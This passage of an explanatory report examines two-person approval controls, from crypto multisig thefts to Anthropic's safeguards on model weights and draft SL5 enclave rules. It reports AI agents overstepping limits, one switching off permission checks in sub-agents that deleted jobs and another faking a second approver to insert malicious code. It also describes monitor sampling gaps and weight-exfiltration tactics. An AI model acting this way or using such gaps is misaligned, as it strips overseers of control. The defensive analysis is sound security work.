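Even when an approval is bound to a file's fingerprint, the approver may not know which file she is approving. If the same website displays the file and the fingerprint, a thief who controls the site can show her a harmless file beside the fingerprint of the one he wants to steal. She needs to get at least one of the two from another source.

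CertiK recommends that signers use a second device to calculate a short code from the transaction data, then compare it with the code on the hardware wallet. This works only if the second device shows what the transaction does and gets the data independently. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital after compromising several developers' own computers. According to CertiK, Safe's website looked normal on those computers, and simulating the transactions beforehand revealed nothing wrong.

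Software can help by translating an instruction into plain language. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes a tool that reconstructs the meaning of what a user is about to sign. If every signer used the same copy, a thief could try to alter the tool instead of the website. It would be safer if at least one signer used a different program maintained by different people.

Rivas and colleagues suggest two other measures. Bybit could have used a simpler contract that only made payments, because a hardware wallet can display payments readably. It could also have had an internal service check each instruction against fixed policies, such as a list of permitted addresses. The service would have to block a bad instruction before the third signature, because the contract obeyed any instruction with three valid signatures and the thieves submitted the fraudulent one themselves. One solution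 is to make the service a compulsory extra signer.

Separate devices can also be compromised. In October 2026 Ledger reported that at least one of its hardware wallets, bought through a reseller in Southeast Asia, contained an unauthorized implant. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that owners of more than 300 wallets lost an estimated $86 million to $93 million. The implants copied secret recovery phrases and did not falsify the display, but someone who can add a chip to a device might also be able to change what it shows.

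### What Safe and Bybit changed

Besides adding the signature check, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. Bybit (2025) later said that it had moved most of its funds out of Safe wallets on the day of the theft and was evaluating alternatives.

Three or four months before the theft, Bybit's staff found that Safe did not work properly with their other security systems, but the company kept using it. "We should have upgraded and moved away from Safe," Zhou told The New York Times, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*. An executive at Ledger, which sells a competing product, also argued that Safe suited hobbyists better than exchanges.

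### Later thefts

Thieves deceived signers again in April 2026, when they took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. According to BlockSec (2026), they induced two of the five people who controlled the platform to sign malicious instructions in advance. As in the Bybit case, the signers' hardware wallets failed to prevent the deception. Cyfrin's *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* explains that the signers could not verify what they were signing. Cyfrin supports proposed standards for Ethereum and Solana that would make such instructions readable.

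This time the thieves met Drift's contributors in person and worked with them for six months to win their trust, rather than relying on one altered website. Signed instructions on Solana normally expire soon after signing, but the thieves also exploited a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. An approval should therefore have an expiry time as well as a fixed content and destination. If the Drift signatures had expired after an hour, the thieves would have had much less time to gather them and choose when to use them.

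As far as is known, other large thefts did not involve deceived approvers. Binance, another exchange, lost $6.34 billion in October 2026, more than four times as much as Bybit. The thieves used a stolen software credential to carry out the transactions, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a blog's summary of the company's initial report. In November, thieves took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, after a flaw in a shared software library let them extract pieces of its keys from several computers. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* describes a failure of independence like Bybit's, but the shared part was the software guarding the keys rather than a display.

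### Why threshold signing is still worth having

A thief who stole one Bybit signer's key could not have moved any money. This protection is a substantial benefit, since thieves took $304 million from the exchange DMM Bitcoin in May 2024 by stealing private keys. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on services that move assets between blockchains, recommends shared wallets for this protection.

The Bybit theft does not show how often shared wallets fail, because a $1.5 billion theft is widely reported, while a thief who steals one key and finds it useless may go unnoticed. The sensible response is to keep the signature threshold and give the signers independent ways to read what they sign.

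The same weakness can exist in data releases. OpenSAFELY's two output checkers vote separately, but both read the results in Airlock. Someone who could alter Airlock might show them a harmless table and release a different file. The checkers could detect this if a separate program, run by different administrators, displayed the file awaiting release and calculated its fingerprint.

However, data is harder to verify than a payment. An approver can read a payment's address and amount on a small screen, but not a 200-megabyte file. A matching fingerprint proves only that the released file is the one she approved, so if she misses stolen data hidden in it, the system will release that data too. Bybit learned of its loss within the hour because the money was gone, but the theft of copied data can go unnoticed for years, as it did with the Navy's key lists.

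## Two-party control of model weights at AI developers

A thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the originals in place, as John Walker did with the Navy's key lists, and the developer can't recall the copy. Anthropic therefore requires two people for access to its weights. It has published several accounts of how this works, but they are better evidence of what the company intends than of how well its employees follow the procedure.

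In 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control of every system that developers use to build, train, host and deploy their most advanced models. It wrote that large technology companies already used such controls widely to defend against their most capable attackers and reduce the risk from insiders, and that even young AI companies without much money could adopt them. It also suggested that governments could require the controls of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. Anthropic was still introducing the controls itself at the time.

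### How an employee gets access

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the procedure. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights goes through these steps:

1. She authenticates with a physical security key, a small device that proves who she is.
2. She gives a justification for the request.
3. A second party authorizes the request at the time she makes it.
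4. She gets access for a limited period, after which it ends automatically.

An intruder who has only an employee's password fails at the first step. If he has taken over a laptop where she is already logged in, he still has to invent a plausible reason for access and persuade a colleague to approve it. Because access expires automatically, he gains little by hijacking her account weeks after she finished the work. Anthropic similarly says the main benefit is that the compromise of any one account is less likely to expose the weights.

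The description doesn't specify who may approve a request, whether the requester chooses that person, or whether anyone monitors the requester after approval. Some secrecy about approvers is sensible, since the Brink's-Mat robbers succeeded partly because they knew which guards to threaten. But Anthropic could explain how it selects approvers without naming them. The selection method matters because a thief who can choose the approver needs only one willing colleague.

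At Anthropic, the second person decides whether a colleague may access the weights, whereas an output checker at OpenSAFELY sees the table that a researcher wants to release. A separate control at Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data, which the security team could notice and block.

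In 2025 Anthropic called these bandwidth limits preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limits also required the company to learn how data was leaving its systems.

### Who the security standard leaves out

Two-party control was one of more than 100 new measures that Anthropic introduced for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it first applied to its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," including attempts by criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state-sponsored hackers who were not specifically targeting Anthropic.

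The standard covers what Anthropic calls basic insiders but excludes sophisticated ones. A basic insider has no persistent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or "can request time-limited access" to them. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill, so a security expert who has no access and cannot request it is a basic insider.

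The ASL-3 standard therefore does not cover theft by anyone who can request access to weights through the two-party system. Anthropic does not promise that it can stop two employees who agree to steal the weights, or one who lies to an honest approver. The second approval may still deter or catch them, but the standard is not proof that two-party control defeats collusion.

The standard covers a criminal gang that steals an engineer's password, which is where a second approval helps most. It seems not to cover the same gang bribing the engineer, because the theft then depends on a sophisticated insider. Attackers can choose either method, so making accounts harder to steal gives them more reason to try bribery.

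Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said the earlier policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" and called the change a minor revision to a footnote. The change was significant because the explicit exclusions now also covered insiders without a foreign backer, such as an engineer with a grudge.

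Anthropic promised at the time to keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, its *Risk Report* (2026) explained that defending against these insiders and the most capable state hackers would take more investment in security than the company had yet made. This is more useful than the NSA's claim to have completed measures that its auditors found unfinished, because it tells outsiders which attackers the system may not stop.

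### What would hinder two colluding employees

The February 2026 report lists ten notable security controls. Two-party control now covers "other sensitive resources" as well as weights. The table compares how seven of the ten would affect an intruder and a colluding pair, based on inferences from Anthropic's descriptions, not test results.

| Control | Intruder with one stolen password | Two employees with approved access |
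|---|---|---|
| Physical security keys | Needs the key as well | Have their own keys |
| Company-approved devices only | Needs one of those devices | Have their own devices |
| Approval by a second employee | Has to deceive someone | Approve each other |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Soon loses a stolen session | Log in again |
| Limits on where anyone may store weights | Can't copy them to outside storage | Face the same limits |
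| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Needs a long time to remove them | Need the same time |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | May stand out | May have a plausible excuse |

The first four controls mostly verify people's identities and confirm that a colleague has agreed. Two colluding employees can pass these checks without faking anything. The limits on storage and bandwidth are more useful against collusion because they apply no matter who is copying the data, provided that neither employee can change the limits.

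Control over the software is therefore as important as control over the weights. At Bybit, for example, thieves deceived every approver by altering one website. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems, assigns critical parts of that code to particular teams, and makes programmers sign their changes cryptographically. It also uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This gives human reviewers more time for dangerous changes, but only if the system classifies those changes correctly. A classification error defeated the controls at Minot, where airmen never applied the nuclear rules to missiles they thought were unarmed.

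### Exceptions, redactions and audits

In its 2025 account, Anthropic acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and bypasses, but did not say how many or whether any affected two-party control. It planned to reduce their number and better track how quickly it resolved them.

Some exceptions to two-party approval are probably unavoidable. A server that answers customers' questions has to load the weights whenever it restarts, even if no one is available to approve it. But each exception is a way around the approver, so the rule's strength depends on how many exceptions there are and who can create them.

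The February 2026 report doesn't settle this, because Anthropic removed part of its note on two-party control for public safety reasons. In its second report, published in August, Anthropic again listed ten controls, redacted caveats on six and didn't identify the six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a detailed reading by the security blog rud.is.

These redactions are reasonable, since a published list of gaps would help thieves. The NSA's audit had many redactions too, but the auditors had inspected the server rooms themselves and published a verdict on each measure. Readers of Anthropic's reports have to trust the company about both the controls and the importance of what it removed.

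Anthropic says that third-party auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds several general security certifications and hires specialists to attack its systems. Its policy calls for independent tests of whether a sample of the controls works in practice.

A design review can show whether a procedure would work if people followed it, but not whether they do follow it. Anthropic could publish the number of requests for weight access each year and the share that approvers refused, neither of which would help a thief much. It could also have outsiders submit requests with poor justifications and report how many were approved.

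An outside reviewer could read the redacted passages. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the report.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Anthropic's employees also approve actions by AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as writing and running code. The company's coding tool usually has to ask the user before running a command that isn't on the user's permitted list. In the February report, Anthropic judged this check to be weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought this was probably because users hardly ever see a malicious command and so become less cautious. Most users also let the tool make code changes without asking.

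Volunteers who searched images for rare targets showed a similar decline. The same could happen to people who approve access to model weights, since nearly all the requests they see are presumably honest. But they probably see far fewer requests than a programmer does, and the higher stakes may keep them more alert.

Anthropic also uses another AI model as a checker. In February it examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. In an early test, the model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Other software filtered and summarized them, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

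By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors covered some kinds of agent activity completely but sampled only 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic. If the sampling is random, there is an 18% chance that the monitors would examine at least one of 100 requests an agent made in that category. Sampling at this rate may be enough to discover a common fault, but it is poor protection against a single theft.

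rud.is also recounts an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this only because the jobs disappeared. It believed that the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but it couldn't confirm this because it had no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

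This account raises a problem for any system that grants access to a person, although nothing in it suggests that the agents touched model weights. If an employee is approved to work with weights and then starts several agents from the same session, her approver may have given them access too, without knowing they exist. The approval should therefore specify which programs may use the access as well as which person.

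An AI agent can also play both roles. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. rud.is reports that one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. The agent could create both accounts because the site let strangers register. Physical keys would make this trick much harder at Anthropic, unless the agent can control a computer where the second employee has already logged in.

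### Staff at cloud companies

Anthropic's models also run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so people who don't work for Anthropic maintain some of the machines that process its weights. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security, including protections against insiders, access records and approval controls for deploying models. But a technician at a cloud company doesn't need Anthropic's approval to open a server cabinet, so the physical protection of those servers depends on the partner.

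In an online exchange about the policy, a critic argued that Anthropic was promising more than it could deliver. The ASL-3 standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams, and the three cloud companies have commercial reasons to want a rival's weights. The critic argued that a team at one of them, with an executive's support, could get unlimited physical access to a machine and probably extract the weights. The critic thought such a theft was unlikely but fell within the scope of Anthropic's promise.

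An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders covered this case. The critic answered that few readers would think of another company's executives as Anthropic's insiders. The employee said he had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to weights. On that reading, the standard covers cloud staff who can reach a machine but are not authorized to access the weights. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners. Another employee said the ASL-3 protections applied to cloud systems without exception.

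They also disagreed about whether the theft was technically possible. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such protections. Both could be right, since a design that stops an administrator from logging in may still fail against a team that takes the server apart.

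The critic was right that the wording is unclear. The policy defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights," which could include a cloud technician who has no permission to see the weights. The employee said he would argue for clearer wording, but Anthropic used the same phrase in February 2026. The company could easily replace it with "authorized access to model weights" if that is what it means.

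The employee's broader defence was that ASL-3 mainly aims to keep dangerous models away from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that a theft by Microsoft or Google would add little to that danger. This is a good reason to give rival companies a lower priority, but it weakens as models become more capable, because a rival's stolen copy could be stolen again, and the rival might protect it less carefully than its own work.

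### Using a model without stealing its weights

A two-party rule for weights doesn't protect a model from people who get unauthorized access to a running copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a platform to get a key to Anthropic's API, which lets software query its models. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the usual filters against requests about biological weapons.

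Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, which matters because Anthropic could cancel the key but could not have cancelled a stolen copy of the model. While the key worked, the contractors had some of what a weight thief would want, and no second person had to approve their access.

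The August report also disclosed a larger failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block requests about biological weapons were off for all traffic from the contractors who rate the models' answers. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to rud.is. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

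If the setting that lets someone skip the second approval also stops the system from recording requests, nobody will know how often people bypass the two-party rule. A developer can avoid this by keeping the log on a separate system and requiring two people to approve any change to the setting or the log.

### Plans for stricter protection

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest apply once AI systems can do the work of large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed it up. At that point, the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels in a 2024 report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights. This security should make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing or altering a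 model.

The recommendations also cover the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes. Under them, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls or monitoring to keep everyone, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules on the use of its models. The nuclear two-person rule is narrower, since it restricts missile crews but not the president.

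Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers slow down while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That is a serious argument against a long pause or a very expensive security programme. It is much less persuasive against rules that would hardly slow a company down, such as requiring the chief executive to get a second approval before using the most sensitive systems.

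Under its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or AI systems. This could help detect colluding employees, because the search would cover what they do after one approves the other's request. Someone would also need to supervise the people who can edit the records.

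The roadmap also covers isolated environments, which would cut off the systems holding the weights from less protected networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years and postponed the deadline for a prototype from May to September. In October it reported that it had broadly met the goal. It had built prototypes of its main workflows, mostly to learn how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future."

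Anthropic graded this work itself, and the prototypes did not focus on providing physical security to match the isolation. The company has since added physical security to its goals for July 2027 because it is building more of its own data centres. This will make it less dependent on other companies' technicians, but also responsible for deciding who may be alone with a server.

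## Sign-off for data leaving a weight enclave

A developer that isolates the computers holding its model weights still has to let some data out. Researchers need measurements from training runs, staff need the model's answers, and a company with two data centres may want to move the weights between them.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for weight enclaves. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, and its acknowledged contributors include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. A system at that level should plausibly withstand a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. Current best practice at AI developers doesn't reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's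 *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

No developer has to follow the draft. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), itself a draft, describes a lack of established standards for securing AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that NIST's document is voluntary for private companies and leaves personnel and physical security to a related initiative.

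### How the enclaves would work

An SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. Its weight enclaves hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Staff can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature.

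Data that leaves an enclave normally goes to the rest of the isolated network, where staff and AI systems do most of their research. A thief who gets weights out of the enclave therefore still has to get them out of the network, but many more people and programs can now reach the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on a hardware device that limits the bandwidth out of the enclave, so stealing the weights would take a long time even if nobody noticed the theft. This works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. The draft gives no figure for the cap, which each developer would set according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

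The table assumes that the weights take up one terabyte and that a thief can use the whole allowance.

| Outbound limit | Time to remove one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1,000 megabytes a second | 17 minutes |

Under a limit of one megabyte a second, copying out the weights would be slow, but a model that writes 200 bytes of text a second for each user could still serve 5,000 users at once.

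A thief could cut the 11.6 days to 5.8 by storing each number less precisely, in half as many bytes, and the stolen model might still work well. A more cautious thief could use only a tenth of the allowance, hide among normal traffic and finish in 116 days. The developer therefore has to track the total data leaving over months as well as the rate. Thiergart and colleagues call for such accounting, along with monitoring for unusual traffic and for data hidden inside other data.

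Anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that someone carries to another site.

### What the draft requires of two people

The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls, adding guidance and filling in some of the blanks. For dual authorization, AC-3(2), Thiergart and colleagues let each developer decide which actions require it, "with emphasis on operations involving covered models or cryptographic keys protecting them." Covered models are those the developer decides need SL5 protection. For "weight operations", at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone at the highest of five screening levels. Developers can enforce the rule with split keys or multi-party authorization.

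The physical rule is in PE-2(3). Weight enclaves are in hardened areas called Red Zones, where "two authorized individuals must be present at all times." Only custodians may enter unescorted, and a custodian must stay with anyone else. It is unclear whether a custodian and the visitor she is escorting count as the two authorized individuals. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear rules avoid this ambiguity by requiring two qualified escorts. Unlike those rules, the SL5 draft doesn't require the second person to be able to recognize a wrong act.

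The draft requires human review of some incoming data, under AC-4(9), but does not require a person to look at outgoing files. The AC-4(9) review covers material that automatic detectors have quarantined as possibly malicious, such as poisoned training data, and the developer may review just a sample of it.

For large transfers, the SL5 draft requires encrypted media with "appropriate physical safeguards" but includes no approval procedure. If a developer treats copying weights to a drive as a weight operation, two people must authorize it. The draft still leaves open whether the requester may be one of them, who selects them, what they check, when their approval expires and who confirms that the drive arrived. It also doesn't specify who may raise the bandwidth limit. NIST's control CM-5(4), which requires dual authorization for changes to system components that the organization lists, would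 suit this purpose, but the draft does not include it. Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces the control's text.

Timing partly explains these gaps. The first version covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, whereas a developer could write an approval procedure in a few weeks. A separate document covers custodians' duties in more detail. The developer still needs to sort its outbound data early, because it can't choose a sensible bandwidth limit until it knows how much data has to leave the enclave.

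### Which data a person could usefully approve

Outbound data falls roughly into four classes. Changes to the limits and permitted channels count as one class because a single change can let everything else out. The frequencies in the table are assumptions about a large developer.

| Class | How often | Can a person judge the request? | Cost of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of weights | A few times a month | Yes, from its purpose and destination | Permanent loss of the model |
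| Changes to limits or channels | A few times a month | Usually, if the change is small | Possible loss of every model in the enclave |
| Research files, such as logs and measurements | Hundreds a day | Only in part | Usually small, occasionally a valuable secret |
| Ordinary model outputs | Millions a day | Yes, one at a time | Tiny for one output, larger in bulk |

An approver can sign off on a copy of the weights without reading a terabyte of numbers, which nobody could do. Every copy is dangerous, so she has to decide whether this one should exist and whether it is going to the right place. She can answer both questions by checking the plan for the second site and phoning the people there.

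Sign-off works even better for changes to the limits, provided the changes are easy to read. An approver can see the danger in raising the cap from 1 megabyte a second to 1,000, but may miss it in 4,000 lines of new software for the device that enforces the cap. Developers should therefore keep the limit and the list of permitted destinations in a short, separate file, and send changes to the device's software through a slower technical review. NIST's draft recommends final human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production, but does not require two people to approve them.

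Research files are much harder to review. If researchers export 200 files a day and two reviewers each spend five minutes on every file, the reviews take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 staff-hours a day, which is the full working day of more than four people. In five minutes, someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through only 1,250 of the roughly 33 million words in a 200-megabyte text file.

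The second reviewer may add little. If each reviewer misses 70% of files with stolen data hidden in them, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 60% of those files will get past both. The developer would spend nearly 17 staff-hours a day on second reviews to lower the miss rate from 70% to about 60%. The 70% figure is an assumption, but a thief who hides data in the last digits of a set of measurements could easily push it higher.

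Output checkers at research data enclaves do better than reviewers of training logs because they know what to look for, such as a count of three patients in a small table. Training logs have no standard form, so a reviewer may not know what a harmless one looks like.

People cannot sign off on every ordinary output. If staff and AI systems receive a million answers a day, checking each for ten seconds would take almost 2,800 hours. The danger also lies in the total number of answers. NIST describes how attackers can collect large numbers of a model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation. A person reading those answers one by one would see nothing wrong, but software can count how many each account receives.

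Two-person sign-off is therefore worth the effort for copies of weights and changes to limits or channels. Automatic limits should govern ordinary outputs. All research files need automatic checks, and a small share need human review.

### Where this division is weakest

The division depends on putting each file in the right class. A thief would label a piece of the weights as a log, and an honest mistake could do as much damage, as it did at Minot. A developer can reduce this risk by classifying data by its route and format instead of its label. Everything that leaves on a drive would count as weights, and so would any file in a format the automatic checks can't read. The Defense Security Service treated compressed archives in much the same way.

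A thief could still split one terabyte of weights into 5,000 files of 200 megabytes and export ten a day for 500 days. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) requires outgoing transfers from its computing centre to go through review and release "regardless of size". This prevents people from avoiding review by splitting a file, but it doesn't help if every piece looks harmless.

Reviewers can check a small sample of exports and still have a good chance of catching a thief. Suppose that software checks all 200 daily exports and sends 20 to two reviewers, ten because they look unusual and ten at random. The reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day, instead of the 33 hours needed to review all 200. About 5% of the thief's 5,000 files, or 250, would reach the reviewers at random. Even if the pair had only a 1% chance of recognizing each file, independent of the others, they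 would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. The chances wouldn't be independent if the reviewers didn't understand the file format, because they could then pass all 250.

Random sampling does little to protect a secret that fits in one file. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research that could help a rival build a comparable model, and a description of a new training method might fit on a single page. The sample would include that page about one time in 20, and the bandwidth limit wouldn't slow its release. A developer has to protect such secrets mainly by limiting who knows them. Sign-off can help when someone openly asks to publish or share a method, because a knowledgeable colleague can read and understand the page.

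### Moving weights to another site

The following procedure is one way a developer could fill the draft's gap for physical media. An engineer wants to move one terabyte of weights to an enclave in another city so that staff there can run the model.

1. **Request.** The engineer enters the model's version, the destination and the reason, and the system adds an expiry time. Software inside the enclave encrypts a copy of the weights, calculates its fingerprint, or hash, and locks it. She can't swap the file after approval, and nobody can save the approval for later use, as the Drift thieves did.
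2. **Assigned approvers.** The system picks two approvers at random from outside her team, at least one of them a custodian. This prevents her from choosing an accomplice. If she cancels and resubmits the request, she gets the same two people.
3. **Separate display.** Each approver reads the fingerprint and destination on a device that takes them directly from the locked copy. Different administrators maintain this device, and it doesn't use the request system's software. One approver also phones the other site, using a number from the staff directory, to ask whether it expects the weights. These checks address the false screen that deceived Bybit's executives, as well as requests from a stolen account.
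4. **Copying.** Two other custodians write the drive together. The writing machine accepts only a file whose fingerprint and destination both approvers have signed, and it makes one copy. The custodians seal the drive in a numbered bag. A lone custodian can't make a spare copy for himself, as Walker did with key lists.
5. **Carriage.** Two people carry the bag to the other site. If someone robs them, the thief gets only encrypted data, because the decryption key has stayed in the first enclave.
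6. **Receipt.** Two custodians at the destination compare the bag number and fingerprint with the request and confirm the drive's arrival. If the first site hears nothing by a fixed time, it withholds the key and starts an investigation. Otherwise a missing drive could go unnoticed, as the warheads from Minot did.
7. **Log.** A separate system records the request, the approvals and refusals, each write to a drive, and the receipt. Neither the requester nor the approvers can edit it. Every month an auditor compares the number of drives written with the number that arrived and the number that staff later destroyed. This guards against the poor record-keeping that the NSA's auditors found.
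8. **Emergency path.** If a fire threatens the only copy of the weights, one custodian and the security officer on duty can approve the transfer without waiting for a random draw. They may send it only to a destination that the developer registered in advance, and someone else must review the decision the next day. This avoids a lockout without giving a thief a quick way to send weights somewhere new.

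The decryption key needs as much care as the drive. It might be only 32 bytes long, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second would barely delay it, and someone who had already copied the encrypted drive could then decrypt the whole model. The two approvers should therefore authorize the key's release separately, after the receipt. The draft would also require AI chips in the enclaves to prove their identity and show that they are running authorized software. The first site could then send the key only to chips that pass, so even the custodians at the destination would never see it.

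ICANN films its key ceremonies, but Thiergart and colleagues ban collaborative devices, including cameras and microphones, from Red Zones. A developer may therefore have to rely on the two custodians and the writing machine's own records instead of video. This makes it more important that both custodians understand the copying procedure and that neither can alter the machine.

Each transfer takes a lot of staff time, but the monthly total is small. If each approver spends 20 minutes on a transfer, two custodians spend an hour at each end, and two couriers travel for four hours, the transfer takes less than 13 staff-hours. Three transfers a month would take 38 staff-hours, only slightly more than reviewers would spend on research files in a single day if two of them checked every export.

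The case for approving each transfer separately would be weaker if transfers were more frequent. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call speculative, of training one model at several sites that exchange updates daily on physical media. A daily exchange between two sites would take roughly 380 staff-hours a month. A large developer could staff this, but the approvers would soon expect every request to be routine. It would be better for them to approve the schedule and destinations once, for a limited period, and let software confirm that each drive matches the plan. Two people should still handle every drive, and any departure from the schedule should need a new approval.

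### Objections to sign-off

Delay is a weak objection to requiring sign-off for weights, because a courier who waited a day for approval would still deliver them long before the network could transfer them at 1 megabyte a second. The objection is much stronger for research files. A researcher who has to wait two days to see why an experiment failed will look for a way around the reviewers, and her manager may help her. Automatic checks can release most files within seconds, which removes much of the temptation.

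Opaque files are a better reason for doubt, since an approver can't vouch for a file she can't read. The developer could have a program in the enclave turn a raw log into a table of averages with a fixed number of digits, which leaves less room for hidden data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest similar steps to save bandwidth, such as combining results and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. When researchers need the raw log, they could analyse it inside the enclave with approved tools, though someone would have to test and sign that additional software.

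Automatic budgets are the main defense against small transfers that add up. A developer could limit how much each person, each project and the whole enclave may send out in a month. The limit for the whole enclave matters because several people, or one person with several accounts, could send out a lot of data without exceeding any individual limit. If the enclave's limit were 50 gigabytes a month, a thief who used the entire budget would need 20 months to remove one terabyte. Researchers would complain long before then that they had no budget left. Raising the budget would count as a change to the limits, so it would need two approvers.

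Sign-off does not stop software from sending data without a request. A program in the enclave might have a hidden function that packs weights into ordinary answers, or an administrator might know of a port that bypasses the request system. In both cases, even attentive and honest approvers would see no request to review. The approval therefore has to control the channel itself. The writing machine should not work without both approvers' signatures, and the device that enforces the bandwidth limit should not accept commands from computers inside the enclave. Two people should also review any program before it is signed to run there, because it may later handle millions of outputs that nobody reads.

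An AI system can also make the request. NIST counts autonomous AI agents among the insiders who might misuse their access. Thiergart and colleagues consider models that might try to copy themselves out, though their draft has no measures specific to that threat yet. An agent could reasonably ask to export a measurement under the same budgets as a researcher. If it asks to move weights or raise a limit, a named employee should take responsibility for the request, and two other people should approve it.

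AI systems could also help with reviews, especially of long logs that people can't read in five minutes. They would be most useful for choosing which files people should examine. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same things, and a persuasive instruction hidden in a file might mislead both, so approval from both should count as one check. A model should not be the only reviewer of files that could contain its own weights.
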